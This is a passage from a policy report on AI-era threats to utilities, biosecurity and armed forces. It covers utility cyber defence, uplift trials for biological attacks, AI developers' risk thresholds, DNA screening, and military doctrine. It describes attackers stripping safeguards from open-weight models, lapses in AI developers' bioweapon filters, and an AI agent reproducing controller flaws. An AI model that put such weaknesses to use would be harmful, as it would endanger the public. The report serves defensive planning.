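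Ranking costs little beyond staff time, and the operator normally pays. But an operator knows only about its own customers. A minor substation might supply a radar site whose importance the government keeps secret, so defence ministries have to take part, at least by telling the utility which lines matter.

Ranking sites one at a time can also miss the harm from many unimportant devices failing together. In late August 2026, freezers at shops on at least six American military bases heated up and spoiled the food. According to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon probes commissary freezer failures as possible hack* (2026), four officials told Reuters that the Pentagon was treating the failures as a suspected hack, though it had not publicly confirmed one or named a culprit. Investigators were also in touch with France, where a cyberattack in October overrode the temperature controls of cooling units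 at more than 350 businesses, and some units caught fire.

No source reports that AI played a part in either case. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Suspects Cyberattack After Freezers at Six US Military Bases Switched to Heating Mode Overnight* describes a laboratory test in which an AI agent reproduced known flaws in a refrigeration controller in about 28 minutes, for about $6. The agent needed extra tools and guidance from researchers for the hardest flaw, and nobody has established that the American freezers used that brand of controller. Losing the contents of one freezer is a nuisance, but a planner who ranks food supply should consider what would happen if every freezer with the same controller failed in one night.

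The operator should next map what each vital function depends on, recording who owns each connection, what passes through it and how long the plant can run without it. The obvious connections are to office systems, suppliers, cloud services and neighbouring utilities, but a shared login server or a clock signal from the internet is easy to miss. TechInformed's *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation* reports that operators should assume that phones, internet and suppliers may be unreliable in a crisis, and that attackers may already have some access.

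Mapping what a control system depends on takes weeks of work by people who know the plant, and small utilities may have to hire them. daily.dev's *CISA pushes critical infrastructure operators to prepare to work in isolation*, a summary of a CSO Online article, cites experts who say most operators lack a full picture of these dependencies. A map goes out of date whenever a contractor adds a modem. It would also be very useful to an attacker, so the operator should keep a paper copy and restrict access to the digital one.

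### Cutting connections

Taking controllers off the public internet is probably the best value of all the steps. During the July attacks, CISA (2026) urged water utilities to do it as soon as possible, and EPA also recommends replacing factory passwords and requiring a second proof of identity for remote access. The main drawback of disconnecting controllers is inconvenience for the operator. An engineer who used to check a tank by phone may have to drive to it, and a contractor who looks after forty towns will charge more if he has to visit them.

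Many utilities will therefore want a safer form of remote access. The FBI and EPA suggest secure gateways or, for equipment on mobile networks, options such as a private network from the phone company. Nine days after that advice appeared, CERT Polska reported that attackers had reached the smaller Polish plant through a private network of this kind, because a configuration error allowed any device on it to contact any other. CERT Polska found the same configuration to be common in Poland and believes it is widespread abroad. Private networks can still be worth using, but someone has to test which devices on them can connect to each other.

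Separating office networks from operational technology limits the damage when an attacker gets into the office network. In 2021 Colonial Pipeline shut down 8,850 km of fuel pipeline as a precaution after attackers breached its office systems, and the US East Coast had fuel shortages for a week. A company in that position could keep pumping if it were confident that the two networks were separate.

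The Australian guidance distinguishes separation from isolation. Separate networks share no active equipment, such as switches or servers. Isolation means being able to disconnect the vital systems and keep operating. In the guidance's example, a fictitious electricity transmission company isolates itself in stages. It first stops remote workers from reaching the control systems, then stops remote access from its own premises, then cuts all links to the office. After that it drops the less important links to other control systems, and finally isolates the vital systems completely. The company decides in advance what would trigger each stage, so that staff don't have to debate it during an attack.

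Separation is one of the most expensive steps because it requires a second set of equipment and people to run it. A regulated power company can often recover the cost through customers' bills if its regulator agrees, whereas a town has to raise water charges or find a grant. Separation also has security drawbacks. Disconnected systems miss updates, outside specialists cannot see what is happening on them, and staff start carrying files on memory sticks, which may be infected. Utilities with equipment scattered over a wide area may have to settle for well-encrypted links. Even so, separation has a big advantage over patching because it also protects against flaws nobody has found yet.

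### Patching before the attack arrives

Suppose a utility takes T days on average to patch a device, and each unpatched device has the same chance of being patched each day. The share of devices still unpatched after t days is e^(−t/T). If an exploit, a working attack on the flaw, appears on day 5, then e^(−5/30), or about 85%, of the devices are still exposed when patching takes 30 days on average, compared with about 37% when it takes 5.

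The fast utility also deals with its remaining devices sooner, so the gain is larger than the difference between those two figures. Averaged over all devices, the time spent exposed after day 5 falls from about 25 days to less than 2. But if AI lets attackers produce the exploit on day 1, 97% of the slower utility's devices and 82% of the fast utility's are exposed that day. Faster patching still shortens the exposure, but it no longer protects most devices before the exploit appears.

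An attacker may need only one unpatched device. If 37% of devices are unpatched, a site with 20 devices almost certainly has at least one, assuming each device's patch status is independent of the others. If the attacker can reach only two of them, the chance that at least one of those two is unpatched drops to 60%. Patching is therefore far more useful when fewer devices are exposed.

The exponential curve also overstates how quickly plants patch their devices. A waterworks that updates its controllers only during a yearly shutdown will have patched almost none of them by day 5. If 20% of a utility's devices are too old to ever receive a patch, and it patches the rest in 5 days on average, about 49% of all its devices are still exposed on day 5. The FBI and EPA advise operators to keep a rolling 12-month forecast of equipment that will lose support, and to replace or isolate that equipment.

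Installing updates quickly also carries risk. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. A utility can reduce this risk by testing each update on a spare controller and then at one site, though this takes up some of the time saved by patching quickly. Small operators rarely own a spare controller, so a shared test laboratory, paid for by the industry or the state, might help them more than another warning to patch quickly.

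### Running by hand and rebuilding

When the American water utilities lost their controllers, the damage depended partly on whether staff could switch to manual operation. ASD's ACSC wants Australian operators to be able to isolate vital systems for three months while maintaining critical services. Cybersecurity Dive reports that CISA launched an American version of the programme in May 2026, with a less precise target of "weeks to months".

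Running a utility by hand for three months takes a lot of people. A week has 168 hours, so staffing one post around the clock takes more than four full-time workers, before allowing for holidays and sickness. A utility with ten remote pumping stations might need over 40 extra people. It could borrow them from neighbouring utilities after a storm, but not after an attack that hit those utilities too. Retired staff may be the only ones who know how to run the older plants manually, and some modern equipment has no practical manual mode. Local customers usually pay for the training. Practising manual operation has a good chance of passing the no-regret test.

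Isolation comes too late if the attacker is already inside, as in the large Polish plant. The operator then has to rebuild from copies it trusts. The Australian guidance recommends offline backups of the software and settings for every vital system, with spare parts stored near where staff would need them. The FBI and EPA add that operators should check a backup for malicious changes before restoring it, since it may contain changes made by an intruder who broke in months earlier.

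Large spare parts, unlike copies of software, are expensive. Utilities can share a pool of spare transformers, which works well for random failures because few members need one at the same time, but a coordinated attack could empty the pool in a day. There is a good case for spending public money on spares, because a blackout harms many people who are not customers of the utility that failed to buy one. Finance ministries can reasonably ask for a limit on this spending, since a spare may go unused for decades and most transformers are built for a particular site.

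Finally, the operator has to rehearse its plan. ASD's ACSC recommends testing the isolation of all vital systems, because testing only one can miss dependencies they share. A full test costs overtime and might cause an outage, so managers are tempted to discuss the plan in a meeting room instead. They should at least restore one vital system from scratch on spare equipment and time it. In a real crisis, operators will be competing for the same suppliers, fuel, chemicals and incident responders. If a plan relies on a contractor arriving within four hours, the operator should record in it how many other utilities have been promised the same contractor.

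### Giving defenders the best models first

AI companies now try to give defenders a head start. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public and gave it first to large technology companies and groups that maintain widely used software. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, the public version refused advanced cyber requests, and the company planned to expand access with fewer restrictions through its Daybreak programme.

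Defenders gain most from a head start if they find and fix flaws in the few months before open-weight models catch up. Early access also lets AI companies decide who counts as a trusted defender, and attackers could steal any approved user's account. Utilities benefit mostly through their suppliers. A waterworks with three technicians has little use for a frontier model, but would gain a lot if the company that makes its controllers had access to one. Governments that want these programmes to protect infrastructure should press for industrial manufacturers, including those in allied countries, to be among the first users.

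Software can already find and repair some security flaws. In the 2025 final of a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and fixed 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. Planted flaws are an easier test than old industrial code, where a fix that looks correct might stop a pump at the wrong moment.

Maintainers, the often unpaid volunteers who look after a piece of software, then become the bottleneck. They have to check whether each reported flaw is real and whether the proposed fix breaks anything. The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer tool included in a huge number of products, stopped paying for bug reports in January 2026 after a flood of poor ones, many written with AI. If a maintainer receives 50 reports a week and can check 10, the backlog after ten weeks is 400 reports, or 40 weeks of work.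 Reports of serious flaws will wait in that backlog along with the false alarms. Companies that send reports could help by including a tested fix and paying somebody to review it.

### AI agents and "normal accidents"

Utilities could also put AI agents inside their control systems, to save energy or to respond to an intrusion faster than people can. Jackson argues that accidents would then be inevitable. He bases this on *Normal Accidents*, in which the sociologist Charles Perrow looked at technologies such as nuclear power. Perrow thought systems were dangerous when they had both "interactive complexity", which allows small failures to interact in ways the designers did not foresee, and tight coupling, which leaves little time or spare capacity to correct a mistake. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a valve stuck open while a control room light led staff to think it was closed, and they made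 the problem worse before they understood it.

Power grids already have both features. According to Jackson, AI agents add to the risk because they act unpredictably and faster than people can, in systems that are more interconnected than when Perrow wrote. If an agent wrongly disconnected each plant once every 1,000 days on average, a company using it at 200 plants would have a needless disconnection about every five days. If the mistake came from the model that all the plants share, many might disconnect at once.

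Research at Berkeley challenges Perrow's theory that accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems. The researchers studied two such systems, aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and found that constant training and a habit of reporting small errors kept accidents very rare. Perrow's theory also doesn't give an accident rate, which a utility needs to compare an AI agent with the human it would replace. Most of the AI incidents Jackson cites happened in offices and on commercial platforms, so they are weak evidence about the risks in a power station.

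His recommendations don't depend on settling that dispute. He wants operators to limit what agents may do, watch their combined behaviour for anomalies, and be able to block agent traffic without blocking everything else and find out quickly what went wrong. Above all, he wants them to keep a way of running without AI, even though it is less efficient and costs money to maintain. This loosens the coupling by giving people time to think. It is also the easiest safeguard to lose, since a utility that buys agents to cut its wage bill will be tempted to let its staff's manual skills lapse.

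Operators would be sensible to use agents first as advisers that spot odd behaviour on the network and suggest a response. They could then let agents act alone where a mistake is easy to reverse, such as when blocking one office account. Opening a breaker or changing a chemical dose should require a person, or a separate safety device that the agent cannot change.

### What the law requires

Legal duties differ by country and, in the United States, by industry.

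| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Mandatory cyber standards for the high-voltage grid, but not for most local distribution | The NIS2 directive covers most medium-sized and large companies | The 2018 NIS regulations cover larger operators |
| Drinking water | Systems serving more than 3,300 people must assess risks and write an emergency plan every five years | NIS2, as for electricity | The NIS regulations cover suppliers serving 200,000 people or more |
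| Reporting a serious incident | 1 hour for the high-voltage grid; 72 hours for other covered operators under a 2022 law, once CISA's rule takes effect | Warning within 24 hours, fuller report within 72 | 72 hours |
| Largest fines | More than $1 million per violation per day on the high-voltage grid | For essential operators, at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | £17 million |

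American water utilities have the lightest duties. In 2023 the EPA told states to include cyber security in their regular inspections of water systems, but it withdrew the instruction that October after several states and water associations sued. Utilities must still complete an assessment every five years, but many do it badly. In May 2024 the EPA said that more than 70% of the systems it had inspected since the previous September were violating the law that requires the assessment.

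NIS2 is broader and requires operators to manage risks from suppliers, keep backups and plan for a crisis. It also makes senior managers answerable for these duties. National governments had to write the directive into their own law by October 2024, and many missed the deadline. The British regulations leave more of the detail to each industry's regulator. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, was designed to extend them to data centres, companies that run other firms' IT, and critical suppliers. Covering these companies would address a weakness seen in the American water attacks, where the contractor's standard set-up may have mattered more than anything a single town did.

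The American isolation programme is voluntary, but Crowell & Moring's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, predicts that operators will find it hard to ignore after an incident, because regulators, insurers and courts may use it as a standard. This gives a large power company a reason to act early, but a village waterworks is less likely to know about this risk and may not have the money to act on it.

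All three systems set lighter requirements for small operators or exempt them, because compliance costs them more per customer. That was reasonable when a skilled attacker had to choose targets carefully. A government could now extend a few inexpensive duties to all operators, such as keeping controllers off the public internet and holding an offline backup, and pay for them where a utility cannot. Where one contractor serves forty towns, the government could also place the duty on the contractor and carry out one inspection instead of forty.

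## Preparing for AI-assisted biological attacks

A contagious disease could kill far more people than a cyberattack and would keep spreading after the attacker had stopped. Few groups have tried to cause an outbreak, and most failed. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and several years, but its biological attacks in the early 1990s killed nobody. With so few cases to extrapolate from, planners have to ask which obstacles AI could remove for attackers.

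### Four things an attacker needs

An attacker needs knowledge of what to do, the hands-on skill to do it, materials and equipment, and the intent to cause harm. AI should affect access to knowledge the most, because models can find, explain and correct technical information. People disagree about how far it can replace hands-on skill. Attackers would still have to obtain materials and equipment. AI gives few people a new reason to kill, though more might try if they thought they could succeed.

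An attacker must overcome all of the first three obstacles, so the chances of overcoming each one multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone who sets out to cause an outbreak has a 20% chance of acquiring the knowledge, a 5% chance of mastering the practical work and a 30% chance of getting the materials. The overall chance is 0.3%. Perfect advice from AI would raise it to 1.5%, but it could go no higher unless AI also helped with skill or materials. Halving the chance of getting materials would halve the overall chance, however good the AI was. Real obstacles overlap, however, because a trained biologist with a laboratory has already overcome most of them.

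### A trial with 153 novices

Uplift is how much AI help raises a person's chance of completing a task, compared with other sources of help. Early studies mostly measured it with written tasks. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites an OpenAI test of GPT-4 with 100 participants and a RAND planning exercise, neither of which found a significant effect.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience and were given eight weeks in a well-equipped laboratory. They worked alone on tasks that together imitate making a virus from its known genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI,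 with safety filters off. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%).

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had roughly a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. After the trial, they pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which runs from a modest hindrance to considerable help. Multiplying 1.4 by itself for each task in the sequence would overstate the effect, which the same analysis put at only about 1.3 for the whole core sequence.

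People with AI did tend to get further before failing. They were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and learned to grow cells about six days sooner. But both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, and the heaviest AI users did no better than the rest on the cell-growing task.

The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent virologists in eight weeks. It cannot show how much later models would help novices, or how much any model would help an expert. The participants worked in a stocked laboratory, so the trial did not test whether they could set one up or obtain materials. They also did the tasks separately, and some of the tasks were easier than in real work. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

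### Whether skill is still the bottleneck

Besides that trial, sceptics point to the difficulty of laboratory work. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist quoted in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, says that releasing a deadly agent is much harder than following written instructions. Experiments fail, and finding out why takes experience that can't be learned from a textbook. The same article gives scores on a test of virology troubleshooting. Experts averaged 22% on the portions they took and novices with AI scored 28%, but recent models on their own scored 55% to 61%, so the novices got far less out of the models than was available.

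Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) reply in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. They work at the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, which bases the argument on about 60 years of collective laboratory experience. The trial gives them some support, because 55% of the novices without AI learned to grow cells, which experts had expected to be difficult without a teacher.

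Some of the failures in the trial also came from design errors rather than poor lab technique. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the participants' chats and notebooks. One task began with a design step that people could do entirely on a computer, and the models often gave wrong advice about it. Of the 60 people with AI who requested materials, only 29 had a workable design by their last attempt. Twelve of those 29 succeeded (41%), about twice the rate the original figures had implied.

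If all 60 participants had started with a workable design and the success rate had still been 41%, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the participants who found a workable design may have been more able than the rest. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly worded questions better, so a repeat of the trial would probably find more uplift.

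The newer trials don't settle the matter because they mostly test work on paper or on a computer. The 2026 review cites one in which novices with AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with the internet alone. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a much larger trial, with 527 teams, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Overall uplift was below the researchers' threshold, and biology worried them least.

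The sceptics have a stronger case on materials than on skill. No trial has shown that AI makes materials much easier to obtain, and governments can make them harder to get. The evidence on skill is too limited for a government to assume that novices will keep failing.

### The developers' own thresholds

OpenAI and Anthropic each have one threshold for help with known weapons and a higher one for help with new ones. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls the lower threshold High, and a model reaches it in biology if it meaningfully helps people with basic training create a known threat. In July 2025, as a precaution, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

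Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards two months earlier, with Claude Opus 4, because it "could no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with basic scientific training to develop such weapons. It now treats several models as able to give significant help of this kind, which is its CB-1 threshold. A model reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare expertise a well-resourced team would need to design and use a new chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2.

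*Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside review of the public evidence, agrees with Anthropic's conclusion but finds the support for it weak. Anthropic may have relied on fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed help with chemical weapons. On one design test, people may have had two to ten times the model's resources. Anthropic reported no outside check of its conclusion, although SecureBio had reviewed the unredacted chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February risk report. Governments that use CB-2 as a signpost should also know that Anthropic can change it. The company's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, updated the threshold for new weapons.

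AI can already design some working viruses. Hindustan Times' *AI is already changing biology and medicine, but guardrails are necessary* describes an experiment in which researchers made 285 AI-designed viruses of a type that infects only bacteria, and 16 worked. The blogger eukaryote (2026), in *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, doubts that they were new, because the team had trained the model further on close relatives of the virus it was imitating. The experiment is weak evidence about weapons that could harm people, but nobody could have done it a few years ago.

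### Five layers of defence

No single measure stops every attacker, so planners combine several. The costs below are rough.

| Layer | Main cost | Who gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on model access | Refusals that slow down honest biologists | Users of open-weight models, and experts who need little help |
| Screening of DNA orders | Staff time, delays and some lost sales | States with their own equipment, and buyers who find a careless supplier |
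| Disease surveillance | Around $100 million a year for a national wastewater network | Attackers whose agent does not spread from person to person |
| Protective equipment and clean air | About $40 for a reusable respirator, and far more to refit buildings | Attackers whose agent spreads by food or water |
| Vaccines and drugs | More than $10 billion for the American Covid-19 vaccine programme | Attackers whose agent spreads faster than factories can respond |

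AI companies filter dangerous requests and ban suspicious accounts, but the filters can fail without anyone noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in filtering on platforms where contractors rated Claude's answers. Anthropic's review found no clearly concerning misuse, but Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* reports that the company raised its estimate of chemical and biological risk from very low to low but not negligible.

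In September, Anthropic reported about 35 research efforts of possible concern among its users over 30 days. Unlike the novices in the trial, the people in its five case studies were working scientists, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*. The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users* reports that one appeared to be doing work for a military research body. Anthropic could not tell whether any of them intended harm, since vaccine research can look much like weapons research. People like these may already have the skill and materials, so a modest improvement in knowledge could matter more for them than for a novice.

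Scientists routinely buy synthetic DNA online. Responsible suppliers screen each order against lists of dangerous sequences and investigate the customer if something matches. Gammack, an industry executive, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that suppliers who skip these checks can win orders from those who make them. He also warns that AI can design sequences unlike those on the lists, so screening software will have to get better at recognising dangerous functions.

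On 5 November 2026 the White House made DNA screening compulsory for part of the American market. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that researchers with federal life sciences funding will have to use certified suppliers when they buy synthetic DNA or the benchtop machines that make it. The rules take full effect in October 2027, and researchers who break them can lose federal funding for up to five years. Privately funded buyers are exempt. The policy also leaves out machines already in laboratories, as Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out in 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. The US standards agency, NIST, has to test the screening software but is not guaranteed the money to do so.

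Congress could extend screening to every supplier. A Senate bill introduced in January would require suppliers to check both orders and customers, and in June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter supporting mandatory screening, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand have their own initiatives. Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American rules could spread abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want access to the US market.

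In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad and colleagues (2026) want more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders by 2030, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80% of suppliers screened and 90% of those caught a dangerous order, a buyer who chose a supplier at random would have a 72% chance of being caught. A buyer who knew which suppliers did not screen would have almost no chance of being caught, so Monrad and colleagues also want policies and disclosures that do not reveal which suppliers are weak.

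**Disease surveillance.** Hospitals report unusual illnesses, and many countries test wastewater for germs, though most of these programmes look only for germs on a set list. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample and could reveal an unfamiliar germ, but it costs more and few places do it routinely.

**Protective equipment and clean air.** Many countries ran short of masks in 2020. Reusable respirators can be stored for years, and at $40 each, supplying ten million essential workers would cost $400 million. Ventilation, filters and ultraviolet light remove germs from indoor air, but most public buildings were not designed to limit the spread of infection. These measures work best together. If each infected person would otherwise infect three others, a measure that cuts transmission by a third lowers that number to two. A second measure that halves the remaining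 transmission lowers it to one, and the outbreak stops growing.

**Vaccines and drugs.** Britain authorised the first fully tested Covid-19 vaccine 326 days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Governments and companies have since set a goal of 100 days. The US has partly moved the other way. In August 2025 its health department began winding down 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, the type that was quickest to develop in 2020. *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) argues that using AI for defence deserves at least as much attention as the threat. AI can speed up vaccine design, but it will not shorten trials and manufacturing by as much.

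### What two weeks of warning are worth

If infections double every d days and surveillance detects an outbreak t days earlier than it otherwise would, the response starts with 2^(t/d) times fewer infections. For example, if infections double every four days and detection comes two weeks earlier, that is 3.5 doublings, and 2^3.5 is about 11. Instead of starting at 10,000 infections, the response would start at about 900. For the same two weeks, the factor is 128 if infections double every two days and 4 if they double every week.

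The response determines how much of this advantage lasts. If the response makes the outbreak shrink, starting two weeks earlier also cuts total infections about elevenfold. If it only slows the outbreak, so that cases double every eight days, the earlier start cuts infections at any later date by a factor of about 3.4, as long as most people are still uninfected.

Officials can also lose the advantage by spending two weeks arguing about whether the alarm is real. False alarms will be common in a large network. If 100 sites test every day and each test has a one in 10,000 chance of a false alarm, the network will have a false alarm about every 100 days. A government therefore needs a quick second test and an agreed response if it is positive.

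Vaccines cannot be the first response to a fast outbreak. If a vaccine took 100 days to arrive, infections that doubled every four days would double 25 times before then, enough in theory to turn 1,000 infections into more than the world's population. If masks and clean air lengthened the doubling time to 20 days, infections would double only five times, to about 32,000.

### Why open-weight models change the priorities

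Limits on access to AI models do little once attackers can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model and use it unobserved. Open models trail frontier models by months on cyber tasks, and a similar gap in biology would give governments little time to prepare. DNA screening, disease surveillance, masks and vaccines work the same way whichever model the attacker used, so governments have to rely on them more as open models improve.

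Developers can miss cumulative risk when they judge each release separately. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial of whether a pre-launch version of the Beam model helped novices plan a biological attack more than the open-weight Kimi K3 did. The difference was not statistically significant. Comparing a new model with what people can already download is reasonable for a single release, but small increases compound. If five successive releases each raise an attacker's chance of success by 15% over the previous one, that chance doubles.

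Much of the spending on the later layers would be worthwhile even without AI, because they also work against natural disease. In 2021 the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, an American panel, proposed spending $10 billion a year on them. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that Covid-19 would cost the United States about $16 trillion. If a pandemic that bad has a 2% chance each year, the expected loss is $320 billion a year, and the programme would pay for itself by reducing that loss by about 3%. Masks and clean air are also useful in an attack because people can use them before anyone has identified the disease.

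## Adapting the armed forces

Armed forces may have to use ships and aircraft ordered decades earlier to fight an opponent with AGI. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, by Burdette and six colleagues at RAND (2026), examines which of today's design choices would still make sense. It builds on the team's 2025 paper, *An AI Revolution in Military Affairs?*, and divides warfare into four contests: quantity versus quality, hiding versus finding, central versus delegated command, and cyber attack versus cyber defence. The team concludes that the US military should use AI in ways that favour mass, deception, delegated command and cyber resilience, which would mean changing how it traditionally fights.

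### Many cheap systems or a few excellent ones

Western armed forces have spent decades buying fewer and better weapons. In 1979 the American official Norman Augustine found that the unit cost of a new fighter had risen about tenfold every 20 years since 1910. CSIS's *Updating Augustine's Law* recounts his joke that in 2054 the entire US defence budget would buy one aircraft, which the services would have to share.

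RAND's case for reversing this trend uses equations that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War. Suppose side A has A aircraft of quality a, side B has B aircraft of quality b, and each side loses aircraft in proportion to the enemy's remaining firepower:

dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA

It follows that aA² − bB² stays constant throughout the battle. A side's fighting strength is therefore its quality times the square of its numbers, and the stronger side wins if both fight to the end. Numbers are squared because a larger force both fires more shots and takes longer to wear down.

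Germany's Me 262 jet of 1945 was about nine times as lethal as the American P-51, according to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*. Three times as many P-51s would offset that advantage, because the calculation multiplies each side's lethality by the square of its numbers. The same article imagines 300 autonomous jets, each nine times as lethal as its opponents, against 950 cheap drones. The jets' strength is 9 × 300² = 810,000 and the drones' is 950² = 902,500, so the drones win with about √(902,500 − 810,000), or 304, left.

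A crewed Chinese J-20 fighter costs about 4.7 times as much as a robotic aircraft roughly like the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie. Three times as many robots would cost 64% as much as the fighters. At that price ratio, the fighter would have to be more than 4.7², or 22, times as good to be the better buy. RAND suspects that nine to one is about the largest advantage anyone could have over a sophisticated opponent, which would make the robots the better choice. But that estimate comes from a single historical comparison, and AGI might help designers make the expensive aircraft much better.

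The square law also depends on every aircraft being able to find and shoot at any enemy aircraft. The table shows how the example changes when this is not true.

| How the 950 drones fight | Winner | Aircraft left |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | Drones | 304 |
| In three equal waves | Jets | 238 |
| In a series of one-on-one duels | Jets | 194 |

In duels, a force's strength is its quality times its numbers, so the jets lose one aircraft for every nine drones they shoot down. The law can also understate the value of numbers. If each jet carried only two missiles, the jets could shoot down at most 600 drones before they ran out. The equations leave out surprise, retreat and attacks on airfields, which can matter in practice. American pilots, for example, often caught the Me 262 jet as it took off or landed.

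Robotic combat aircraft may save less money than they appear to. CSIS's *CCA Signals a New Era in AI-Driven Air Combat* reports an estimate of $25–30 million for the US Air Force's planned model, about a tenth of the original estimate for a new crewed fighter. However, an article in War on the Rocks argues that most of a fighter's cost does not come from carrying a pilot. If so, a robotic aircraft with the same engine, radar and range would cost nearly as much. To get a cheap one, the air force has to accept a less capable aircraft and expect to lose some, and RAND warns it against adding expensive features to every aircraft. The air force can save on training because robotic aircraft, like missiles, can be stored for years.

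Ukraine's cheap drones cause an estimated 70% of Russian casualties, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*. But most of that fighting happens at short range. Drones that have to cross much of the Pacific need much more fuel and bigger airframes, so large numbers of them are harder to afford.

### Hiding and finding

RAND researchers think powerful AI could help armies hide their forces at least as much as it helps them find the enemy's. AI can go through satellite images and radio signals faster than any team of analysts, but the researchers also describe "fog of war machines", AI systems that would coordinate decoys, generate false radio traffic, and move troops when no satellite is overhead. Armies have run such deceptions before, as the Allies did before D-Day, but success often depended on a few gifted amateurs.

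Suppose an army hides 20 missile launchers among 180 decoys. The enemy's AI flags 90% of the launchers and wrongly flags 20% of the decoys, which gives it 18 real targets and 36 false ones, so only a third of its missiles would hit a launcher. If a better AI wrongly flagged only 2% of the decoys, about 83% of the missiles would hit launchers. The army could bring that back down to a third by using ten times as many decoys, so the outcome depends partly on whether a decoy costs less than the missile it wastes.

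RAND also points out that combining data from many sensors is "NP-hard", meaning that no known method solves every case quickly. However, the finder does not need a perfect answer, and a good approximation may be enough to aim a missile. A stronger argument is that even a superintelligence can't analyse information it does not have.

The Australian military thought in 2021 that AI would mainly be used to "find and fool" in the near future. The Australian Department of Defence's *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles* describes AI as much better than people at spotting objects in clutter, but easy to deceive. A force that buys better sensors should therefore buy decoys too, and test each against the other.

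### Central or delegated command

RAND expects armed forces with AGI to keep using mission command, in which senior officers set the aim and local commanders decide how to achieve it. It does not expect one headquarters to direct every unit, or units to manage without a headquarters. RAND thinks the main constraint is information, which greater reasoning ability cannot replace. A platoon can see things that headquarters cannot, and headquarters knows about units and plans that the platoon does not.

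*Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* gives the example of a Ukrainian officer who receives a single alert about a suspected enemy column and requests a strike. AI sorts the rest of the data for analysts at headquarters. The officer has less information to deal with, but whoever decides what the AI should filter out has a lot of influence over the battle.

Jamming is another reason to delegate decisions to machines. Scharre notes in *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence* that human operators control most of Ukraine's drones remotely, so the drones depend on a communications link. If the enemy jams the link, a drone has to abandon its mission or continue on its own. A drone that continues has to infer what its commander wanted, and today's best models are still poor at inferring what users want.

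### Why adoption matters more than invention

The political scientist Michael Horowitz explains why the first country to invent a military technology often fails to gain the most from it. Britain completed the first aircraft carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but by 1941 Japan and the United States had done more to build their fleets around carriers. In Horowitz's theory, a military innovation spreads slowly if each unit is very expensive or if armed forces have to reorganise to use it. His *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) applies these ideas to AI. AI is a general technology like electricity, and much of it comes from companies that sell to many customers, so the ability of armed forces to reorganise may matter more than where the AI was invented.

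**Procurement.** Suppose a new frontier model comes out every three months. A force that needs 30 days to introduce each one has the newest model about two-thirds of the time, while a force that needs a year is always about four models behind. *Offset X Evolved* (2025), from the American technology think tank SCSP, predicts that forces that can change tactics and equipment overnight will crush opponents "stuck in a multi-year procurement cycle". A ministry cannot replace a warship overnight, but it can require a design that lets crews replace the software without rebuilding the ship.

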